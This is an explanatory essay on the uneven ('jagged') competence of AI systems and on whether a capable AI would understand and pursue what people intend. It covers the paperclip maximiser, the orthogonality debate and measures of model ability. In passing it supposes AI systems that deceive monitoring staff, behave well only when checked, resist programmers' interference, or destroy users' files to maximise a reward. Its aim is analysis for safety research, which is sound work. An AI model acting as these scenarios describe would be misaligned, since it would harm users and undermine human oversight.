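# Evidence of uneven competence in AI systems and what it implies about understanding goals

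## What an uneven competence profile is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or surpass experts at many difficult tasks but still fail at some that most people find easy. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best high-school students. Google's system scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) presents the two results together.

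The upper end has risen a lot since then. By November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) could cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The paper also collects elementary questions that leading models still get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

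Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", meaning a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that no person is equally good at everything, and therefore compares a model with a group, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. A group's abilities are also uneven. Most adults can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but very few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the group would count as smooth. So would a model that was worse than people by the same margin at every task, because jaggedness depends on how ability varies across tasks, not on its overall level.

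An uneven profile matters because people infer one ability from another, which usually works when they judge other people. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that in humans one skill often predicts ability at similar skills. We can expect an Olympiad medalist to know that a mechanic needs the car to fix it. With a jagged system, the same inference can lead people to overestimate or underestimate its abilities, and a user who has just watched a model solve a hard problem has little warning of which easy one it will fail. A pocket calculator is far more jagged than any chatbot, but it doesn't mislead people, because nobody expects a device that does long division to give advice about errands. Chatbots converse fluently on every subject, which encourages people to expect such advice from them.

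A profile also describes a particular model at a particular date. Metz notes that many of the weaknesses critics identified in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be limited to the present stage of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system would remove it by teaching itself whatever it lacked. An old failure is therefore poor evidence about a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) unless someone has repeated the test.

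### Where the term comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early version of uneven competence in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec thought a six-month-old child would do much better. In 1988 he published the general claim, which became known as Moravec's paradox, that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation while the perception and movement that people manage without thinking take a great deal.

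Moravec's paradox clearly separates reasoning from seeing and moving. Language models made that division less clear. Morris and colleagues recall that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, handled complex language tasks after seeing only a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Arithmetic involves symbols and rules, so Moravec's contrast would have led us to expect GPT-3 to do it well.

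The current vocabulary dates from September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues published a field experiment on knowledge workers using AI. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that look about as difficult. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media. His example was from two days earlier, when a leading model had answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reconstructs the exchange that followed. Three minutes after the post, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied with a link to the 2023 paper. Karpathy answered that he now doubted himself and might have come across the expression there.

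The two phrases differ slightly in what they claim. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared tasks that seem equally hard. Karpathy described a starker contrast, with AI performing impressive feats while struggling with "very dumb problems", whereas human abilities, he noted, largely improve together from birth to adulthood. The starker sense has prevailed. Stanford HAI uses "jagged intelligence" to describe a gold medal in mathematics alongside 50.1% accuracy at reading analog clocks, where people score 90.1%. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which announces the internationally backed report, also calls AI performance "jagged".

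### From predicting text to acting as an agent

Most of these systems are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units. The strengths of the connections between those units, known as parameters or weights, determine the output. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters.

Developers first train the network to predict text. They give it a passage, and it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Mitchell's example, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the network's weights so that this word would have received a higher probability. After this process is repeated over an enormous quantity of web pages,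 books and transcripts, the network writes fluently.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses the 15 puzzle to illustrate how predicting words could produce something like problem-solving. In this puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote solutions as sentences in a language with 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of a sentence give the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves, and the full stop marks the solved puzzle. A model that predicts the next symbol in such a sentence is predicting the next move. If its predictions are correct for any scrambled board, it has arguably learned to solve the puzzle.

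Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers add further training stages, called post-training. In one, human workers choose the best of several responses to the same request, and developers use those choices to steer the model towards similar responses. Another stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, needs no human judge. The model attempts thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 and said that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations. The method suits mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and programming, where code passes or fails a test. Metz reports that it works less well for creative writing, philosophy and some sciences, where good and bad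 are harder to define.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. None of this training resembles a human childhood. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy argues that it is unsurprising that models' abilities differ from those of animals, because the architecture, data, training algorithms and especially the optimisation pressures that produced them are different.

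An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a code terminal or email. Willison describes coding agents as models "running tools in the loop". A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of available tools. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file or run a command. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covering ordinary computer work, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% in 2025, within six percentage points of human performance.

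A mistake can do more harm when a model runs as an agent in a loop. If a chatbot recommends walking to the repair shop, the reader can ignore the silly advice, but an agent with the same weakness may send an email or delete a folder before anyone has read its reasoning.

### What a wrong answer can show

A model may get an easy question wrong for at least three reasons. Sometimes it can't do that kind of task, but a single wrong answer isn't enough to show which reason applies.

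A system may fail a task because it lacks the ability. The best evidence for this is failure across many attempts and many versions of the task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six frontier models 85 visual problems of 17 types, such as counting tangled loops or counting the separate regions of a figure. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85, or 10.6%, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved no problems in 11 of the 17 types. Each type had only five problems, so a zero is strong evidence that the ability is missing, but not proof. Presenting the pictures differently might have led to a success, though bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole record.

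Or a model may have the ability but show it only some of the time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Kelly and colleagues built their benchmark to expose this. They grouped questions into families of four close variants and ran each question repeatedly. The five best models scored 100% when one success within four attempts was enough. When they had to succeed every time, across the repeated runs and the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. This suggests that the leading models have nearly all the abilities the test requires but use them inconsistently.

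When a score rewards a single success in several attempts, that success shows ability only if guessing would rarely have produced it. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether to walk or drive, four random guesses would include at least one correct answer 15 times out of 16.

The remaining possibility is that the model has the ability, perhaps quite reliably, but the wording of the question did not prompt the model to use it. If the chatbots that recommended walking could explain, when asked directly, that a mechanic cannot repair a car that is not there, then they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. The short distance would have prompted familiar advice about short trips, and nothing in the wording drew attention to the car. A good way to test this explanation is to reword the question, or ask for the missing fact separately, and see whether the answer changes.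 Repeating the identical question would be a poor test because the model might give the same wrong answer every time. Mitchell notes that models often answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with another that a person would regard as equivalent.

Differences in wording also help explain why users disagree so much about how good these systems are. Morris and colleagues distinguish the jaggedness that developers measure on benchmarks from the jaggedness that users perceive, and list prompting skill among the causes of the gap. But blaming every such failure on the prompt would be too generous to the model. A user can correct the answer with a hint about the car only if they have already noticed what the model missed, and noticing that is the important part of the work.

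The explanations call for different remedies. Taking the majority answer from several runs can help with unsteadiness, but it doesn't supply a missing ability, and it may entrench an error caused by the wording. More than one explanation can also apply to the same case. For example, a model with a weak grasp of a task may succeed in half its attempts, and more often after a hint.

### Failures of perception and failures about purpose

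Easy tasks also differ in the abilities they test, and much of the best-known evidence concerns visual perception. Reading a clock face, following a tangled line and counting mugs without steam all test it. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the newest of these benchmarks. Such results matter for using a model to inspect photographs or operate a screen, but they reveal very little about whether it understands what people want. A person with poor eyesight may misread a clock and still understand that the questioner is afraid of missing a train. Karpathy's example of 9.11 and 9.9 is no more informative on this point, because the error there is in handling numbers.

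Weeraman's question belongs to another category. All the facts are in plain words, and the error lies in connecting the proposed action to the reason for the trip. Other failures of this kind involve context, as when a programming system writes correct code that does not fit the larger application, or consequences, as when an agent completes its assigned step but damages something its user plainly wanted to keep. Morris and colleagues call the dangerous form the "Golem Problem", in which a system with superhuman ability in a narrow domain lacks the common sense to operate safely, and so may pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences.

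The two categories can be hard to separate in practice. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have misjudged what its user cared about, or it may have misread a name on the screen, and we would need a record of its steps to tell which. Questions posed entirely in text avoid this ambiguity, so they are valuable even though they look trivial.

According to an old argument about advanced AI, a system capable enough to be dangerous would also be capable enough to know what people meant. Failures involving goals, context and consequences bear directly on this argument. Does the evidence of uneven competence undermine it? And if a sufficiently capable system does understand what people intend, will it use that understanding when it decides what to do?

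## The argument that a capable system must understand what people intend

Some of the best-known warnings about advanced AI describe a machine that follows an instruction literally, with disastrous results. Melanie Mitchell's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) recounts one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent system has the goal of producing as many paper clips as possible, so it acquires all the world's resources to make them, and humanity dies out. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) collects others. In one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of future AI, a system whose goal is to maximise human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In another, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, a system that has learned about happiness from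 pictures of smiling people covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

A common response is that no machine could be clever enough to do these things and still be stupid enough to think that anyone wanted them. We can write the argument out like this:

1. An AI system able to reshape the world against human resistance must be very good at predicting people.
2. A system that predicts people that well must know what they mean when they give an instruction.
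3. Therefore, such a system will not carry out an instruction in a way that the people who gave it would find absurd.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow, because premises about what the system knows don't establish what it does. We also have to assume that the system uses its knowledge when it decides and that it is trying to achieve what people meant.

The conclusion depends on three claims. The comprehension claim is that a capable system will know what people intend. The application claim is that a system with this knowledge will use it when deciding what to do. The motivation claim is that such a system will aim at what people intend. The two premises, if true, establish only the comprehension claim.

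Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and it deletes the only copies of the family photographs. The deletion could have three explanations. The agent may not have known that people treasure such pictures, which would be a failure of comprehension. It may have been able to say so if asked, but not used the fact when choosing files, which would be a failure of application. Or it may have taken the fact into account and deleted the photographs anyway, because its training had rewarded it for the number of gigabytes freed. Only the last case counts against the motivation claim.

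### The case for the argument

Loosemore, a scientist at Wells College, defends the argument in the most detail. He thinks the scenario with the jars contradicts itself. We would question the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed to make humanity happy by putting people in jars, yet the scenario's author calls a machine with the same idea superintelligent. Loosemore quotes a similar objection from 2006, in which Bill Hibbard argued that the smiley-face scenario requires a system intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

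Loosemore then argues that such a system would know that its abstract concepts fit the world only loosely, that new information can overturn old conclusions, and that limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. In his scenario, the programmers object to the system's plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip. They point out that its reasoning can go wrong and that a plan so contrary to their intentions is a perfect example. According to Loosemore, the scenario makes sense only if the system replies that it doesn't care. He calls the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that once the system has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt the reasoning that led there. He argues that a system that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would be incoherent, and he expects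 it to notice this and redesign itself to be safe. An essay version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, predicts only that the redesign would "(probably)" make the system safer.

An advantage of this version of the argument is that it doesn't assume a machine would share human values. Loosemore requires only that the machine be consistent. But I think the argument still depends mostly on an unstated assumption about motivation.

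A fallible system has good reason to check whether its plan will achieve its goal. If that goal is simply to produce as much pleasure as possible, the programmers' protests show that they chose the goal badly, not that the plan is mistaken. Only a system that already aimed at what the programmers intended would have to treat their protests as a correction.

Loosemore's answer to this problem is for developers to build in "checking code" that compares a plan with the programmers' stated intentions before the system acts. Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, likes the idea but doubts that it is enough, because a system that aims to satisfy its programmers might do so most effectively by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replies that a system required to ask first would have to ask before rewiring anyone. That is a fair answer if the programmers write the requirement correctly, but Yudkowsky worries that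 they could get this code wrong too.

Loosemore also blames the scenarios on a particular design, in which a logical reasoning engine pursues an explicitly written goal. He prefers networks in which many weak constraints jointly determine the outcome, as he believes they do in human brains. Such a system would take much more context into account, and no single badly written goal could ruin it. Today's language models are much closer to this design than to the logical one, but the chatbots that recommended walking to the repair shop show that a network can still miss important context.

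The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker makes this argument in *We’re told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He calls scenarios in which a brilliant AI causes disaster by misunderstanding its instructions "self-refuting". He argues that intelligence includes the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context, so engineers could not build a brilliant machine and forget to include that ability. He also finds it absurd that people gifted enough to build such a machine would give it control of the universe without testing it. Testing is a separate safeguard, which works well against failures that show up in the tests.

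Other parts of Pinker's essay fit badly with his conclusion. When he argues against the fear that AI would seek power, he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, being smart is not the same as wanting to do what people meant. He also describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge about how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. On that view, a machine could have an excellent gadget for chemistry and a poor one for understanding requests.

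In her Quanta essay, Mitchell gives a reason to believe the motivation claim itself. She doubts that a machine could surpass humans at every cognitive task while lacking common sense and waiting for someone to give it a goal. She argues that human intelligence is deeply connected with our goals, values and social surroundings, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests it could exist separately from them. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing. Mitchell later used the phrase "fallacy of dumb superintelligence" for the idea that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects but have no common-sense understanding of them. Herd (2023), in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, quotes her remarks from a public debate and credits the phrase to Loosemore.

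Her evidence comes from humans, whose intelligence and goals evolved together, so it may be a poor guide to machines that developers train in a completely different way. Even if she is right, a machine's upbringing could give it goals that differ from ours. People with ordinary upbringings often understand what others want and ignore it. Her argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that anyone could give a superintelligence a fixed goal, such as making paper clips, than to expect it to share our aims.

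### Knowing what people meant and aiming at it

Critics of the argument usually accept that a capable system would understand what people intend, but deny that it would therefore be motivated to do it. MIRI's Rob Bensinger summed up this position in the title of his 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He was writing about a simple "seed" system that improves itself until it is superintelligent. The programmers have to write the seed's goal while both they and the seed still understand human values poorly. In a passage quoted in Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger says that the programmers' imperfect understanding continues to determine what the system does long after the system fully understands human values.

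A system that understands its goal was a mistake won't necessarily correct it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paper clip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and while it is deciding, its goal is still to make paper clips, so it compares them by how many paper clips each would lead to. In most situations, it will therefore keep the goal it has. Knowing exactly what its programmers would have preferred doesn't change this calculation.

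Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a standard source for this reply. A MIRI research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, cites the book for the point that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal must also be deliberately built to pursue it. The agenda compares such a system with humans, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction but have not turned against contraception. The comparison is loose, because natural selection doesn't intend anything, but it shows that a creature can understand the process that produced its desires without wanting to align them with it.

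Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is probably the most disputed text in this debate. He imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner specifies that she should get as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction leaves other terrible ways to meet the specification, and Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the genie granting it shares all the values that led the person to make it.

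Many readers took this as a prediction that AI would fail to understand what people mean. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay rejecting that interpretation. He points out that the pump isn't an AI and says the story is about how complex human values are. He says this complexity matters for what developers would have to get a superintelligence to want, and that the essay was never about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. If so, a chatbot that can explain why blowing up the building would be a bad rescue doesn't refute the essay. One reviewer of Barnett's post disputes this account, finding it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI. Whatever Yudkowsky meant in 2007, the distinction in his note is sound, because being able to predict what someone wants is different from wanting it too.

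These replies show that a system could understand us without sharing our aims, but not that it probably will. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against treating this claim about what is possible as a claim about what is likely. The likelihood depends on how developers build and train their systems, so we need evidence about real systems to estimate it.

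### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett thinks that language models have already provided some of this evidence. He agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. But he argues that MIRI did expect developers to have trouble specifying those values in a form a machine could use, and then getting the machine to pursue them. Barnett believes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, went a long way towards solving the first problem. A system's knowledge of human values is of little use to developers if they can't access it. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad, and Barnett judged its answers to be nearly as reliable as an average person's.

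He also observed that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked for. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

The order in which AI capabilities arrive also matters. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, developers would have had very little time between the first system that understood their instructions and the first one too powerful to correct. But models became fluent in English while they were still far from that powerful. Barnett quotes Bensinger acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability so early.

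One answer to Barnett is that the difficulty was always to make a powerful system act on good advice, and a model that gives good answers doesn't remove that difficulty. Developers could always have asked a thoughtful person which outcomes were good. Another answer is that training a system to predict better will tend to correct its false beliefs about people, because those beliefs lead to bad predictions. The same training would not correct a wrong goal, because a system can have one without making any bad predictions.

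But developers don't train models only to predict. They also reward behaviour they want and discourage behaviour they don't, which directly affects whatever produces a model's choices. The disagreement is then about how far the results of this training generalise. A system that shares its trainers' aims and one that merely understands what they want to see could behave identically in every situation the trainers think to check, but very differently elsewhere.

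Herd accepts that understanding doesn't produce motivation, but he thinks developers can use a system's understanding to shape its motivation. Because neural networks improve fairly gradually during training, developers could pause once a system grasps human values but before it becomes dangerous, and then direct its motivation towards concepts it has already learned. Training on human preferences already does something like this. A limited number of human judgements can change a model's behaviour in many situations because the model already has the relevant concepts. Herd concedes that this approach would align a system only loosely and that the effect might not survive further learning. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets a more modest target. It argues that developers mainly need systems that follow instructions safely and reject options for rogue behaviour, which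 leaves more room for error than trying to copy human values exactly.

If developers take this route, gaps in comprehension become more serious, because a system that aims to do what people mean is only as safe as its understanding of what they mean. A year after his post, Barnett restated his claim as being that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, and "usually" may not be enough for an agent that acts all day. Suppose that an agent reads its instructions correctly 99% of the time and that its errors are independent. Over 100 instructions, the chance of at least one misreading is about 63%. Mickey's broom pursued its goal too literally, but a system can also lose track of the goal, as the chatbots in the repair-shop example did.

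### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which is the human kind but much more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

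Müller and Cannon then try using the same meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A system with general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, so it becomes doubtful that such intelligence could be combined with just any goal. A system with only instrumental intelligence wouldn't necessarily escape human control. A chess program may play better than any human, but it has no information about anything outside the board. They suspect that an instrumental system powerful enough to threaten humanity would need to understand agents and their intentions, which brings them back to the comprehension claim. They accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still cause very significant damage.

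Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Achieving goals in the world at large takes every kind of reasoning, including reasoning about ethics, and all of it can serve the goal a system already has. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but expects it to judge them by its current goal and so rarely change them. It might change its goal under pressure. In his example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds unless a paper clip maximiser adopts a new goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips if it agrees. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so results in more paper clips. Häggström leaves open some questions about what would happen if there were objective moral truths for such a system to discover.

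His reply seems right about a system that is competent at everything. But he assumes that a superintelligence has every meaningful cognitive ability that people have, and the general intelligence that Müller and Cannon describe is just as broad. Neither side says much about a system that is far better than people at some things and worse at others.

### Where jaggedness enters

"Capable" has two meanings in the argument that a capable system must understand what people intend. It can mean able to have enormous effects on the world, or good at understanding people. The argument relies on the first being evidence of the second, but when a system's abilities are uneven, one ability is a poor guide to another.

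How much a powerful system has to know about people depends partly on where its power comes from. If it relies on persuading officials or deceiving the staff who monitor it, it needs an excellent model of people. It may need to know much less about them if it relies on finding software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Predicting an opponent also differs from understanding a request. A system might correctly predict that an operator will try to switch it off and still overlook something the operator thought too obvious to mention.

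No existing system has reshaped the world against human resistance, so today's failures can't directly refute the premise that such a system must predict people well. They show that a system with expert performance in mathematics or programming can still be poor at noticing what a request is for. Some of these failures, perhaps including the repair-shop answers, may be better evidence that a system doesn't apply what it understands than that it doesn't understand.

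Morris and colleagues connect misuse and accidents with their Golem Problem, in which a system is brilliant in narrow areas but lacks common sense. But they also give a reason why jaggedness, or uneven ability, might make a system safer. A very uneven system may be unable to carry out a plan that spans several domains unless people fill in the gaps. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge. A system with more even abilities could therefore pose a greater risk of escaping human control. For this reason, they want developers to track how a model's weakest abilities improve, as well as its strongest abilities, along with a "jaggedness index" that measures how uneven its abilities are overall.

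Missing skills hinder a system that tries to take control on its own while people resist, but they protect much less against accidents, which may require only permission to act and one bad decision. A coding agent with access to a company's database can erase it without a plan that spans several domains. People may also willingly fill the gaps by connecting a system to new tools or carrying out the steps it can't. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that very jagged systems could transform society long before AI becomes competent at everything. They call for empirical research into how jaggedness relates to real risks, so for now both the Golem Problem and the protection from missing skills are hypotheses.

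### Can the argument be true by definition?

A defender of the comprehension claim can dismiss all the failures of current models by saying that the models are not yet "sufficiently capable". Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Understanding what people intend is surely one of those domains, so a system that was excellent at physics but regularly misunderstood simple requests would not be a superintelligence, unless this domain were one of the few exceptions that "virtually" allows.

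If the definition of sufficient capability includes understanding what people intend, then the claim that a sufficiently capable system will understand this is true but much less useful, because no failure can count against it. Similarly, a sufficiently careful driver never causes a crash, but knowing this doesn't help us decide who should have a driving licence. The claim also doesn't cover a system that becomes dangerous before it meets the definition, so we would still have to find out whether the danger or the understanding comes first.

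Loosemore's argument can support a bolder claim, that no system could become unstoppable without first understanding people well. This claim depends on the order in which abilities appear, and it could be false. The early arrival of fluent language models is some evidence for it. But models with expert abilities still make elementary mistakes about purpose while developers give them more power to act, which is evidence against it. The claim may also hold for some dangers and not others, since deleting the wrong files takes far less understanding than defeating every human attempt to intervene.

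The definition can't establish the motivation claim in any case. It may imply that a system would apply what it knew about people, because exceeding them at practical tasks would require this. But the system would use that knowledge to pursue its own goal. A superintelligent paper clip maximiser could use a perfect understanding of its programmers to work out how to stop them from interfering.

### Evidence for and against each claim

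Researchers can test the comprehension claim fairly directly by describing a situation and asking a model what the person in it wants. The situations need to be unfamiliar enough that the model can't repeat a stock answer, and people need to answer the same questions for comparison. Consistent failure would count against the claim. Because the argument is about future systems, researchers also need to check whether such failures become rarer as models become more capable in other ways.

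Testing the application claim requires asking the same model two separate questions. One checks whether the model knows the relevant fact, and the other poses a decision that depends on that fact without drawing attention to it. A model that always recommends driving will get the repair-shop question right without considering the car, so researchers should also ask about a trip that doesn't require the car and see whether the recommendation changes.

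The motivation claim is the hardest to test. The most informative cases are those in which a model has shown that it knows what people want, but another action would score better on whatever its training rewarded. If it knowingly chooses the other action, that counts against the claim. If it does what people want, that is weaker evidence for the claim, because a system with different aims might behave well whenever it expected someone to check. Researchers also have to rule out the possibility that the model simply overlooked a relevant fact, for instance by reminding it of that fact just before it acts. If it still chooses the higher-scoring action, it probably didn't overlook the fact. If it changes course, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have taken the reminder as a new instruction.

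## Measuring a model's profile across many abilities

If the comprehension claim is right, a model's grasp of what people intend should improve along with its other abilities. To test this, we need scores for many abilities at once, rather than a list of surprising failures, and a way to compare those scores. Raw percentages aren't comparable across tests, because a score of 70% on an olympiad paper would be extraordinary for a person, while the same score on questions about everyday errands would be worrying.

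### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose measuring every task in the same unit, the spread of human scores. For each task they take the average human score and the standard deviation, which measures how far people's scores typically fall from that average. They then work out how many standard deviations separate the model from the average person:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

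A z-score of +2 puts a model ahead of about 98% of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. To stop one extreme result from swamping the rest, Morris and colleagues clip the scores, for example at 3, so that anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √[ Σ(z − mean z)² ÷ N ]

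A perfectly smooth profile has a J of 0. With clipping at 3, J can be at most 3, and it reaches 3 only when half the tasks are at each limit.

Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract visual puzzles. The last row below shows the result of the same formula for an imaginary model with perfect scores.

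| Test-taker | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scorer | 15 | +2.50 | 100% | +1.57 | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are about 3.01 apart, so its J is 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart, so its J is 0.91. The newer model has a more even profile on these two tests because it improved much more at puzzles than at mathematics.

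Morris and colleagues offer a method, not a finding about where AI is heading. They say that they chose the benchmarks only to illustrate it, and they leave the measurement of real models to later research. The tests also limit what the example can show, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer than two points left to gain in mathematics. Once its successor reached 75% on the puzzles, J had to fall to about 1.01 or lower, however much the successor's mathematics had really improved.

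The human averages also come from different groups. The mathematics average is for people who qualified for an invitation-only contest, while the puzzle average is for people in general. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably look far stronger at mathematics, and therefore more jagged.

Two tasks can't represent everything a model does. Two mathematics contests, for example, might have made both models look almost perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose tasks to represent cognitive abilities, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the work people give to models. The same model could have a different index under each choice.

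Clipping hides how far a model exceeds people. Suppose a model is 3 standard deviations above the human average at writing and 30 above it at finding software flaws. Clipping counts both scores as 3, so J is 0 and the model appears smooth. If its skill at finding flaws then doubled, J would still be 0. The unclipped scores therefore matter more than the index to anyone worried about a system with one dangerous talent. Morris and colleagues admit that the clipping limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, or using a median-based measure of spread, which is less sensitive to outliers.

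### Scores for ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI with the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They base that range on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They adapt the theory into ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and measure them with modified versions of human tests.

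| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's, but its profile was no more even. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from about 2.7 points to 3.1, because mathematics and writing reached full marks while long-term memory stayed at zero. This measure differs from Morris and colleagues' index, which uses standard deviations from the human average. Still, the change is in the opposite direction from the Gemini example, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.

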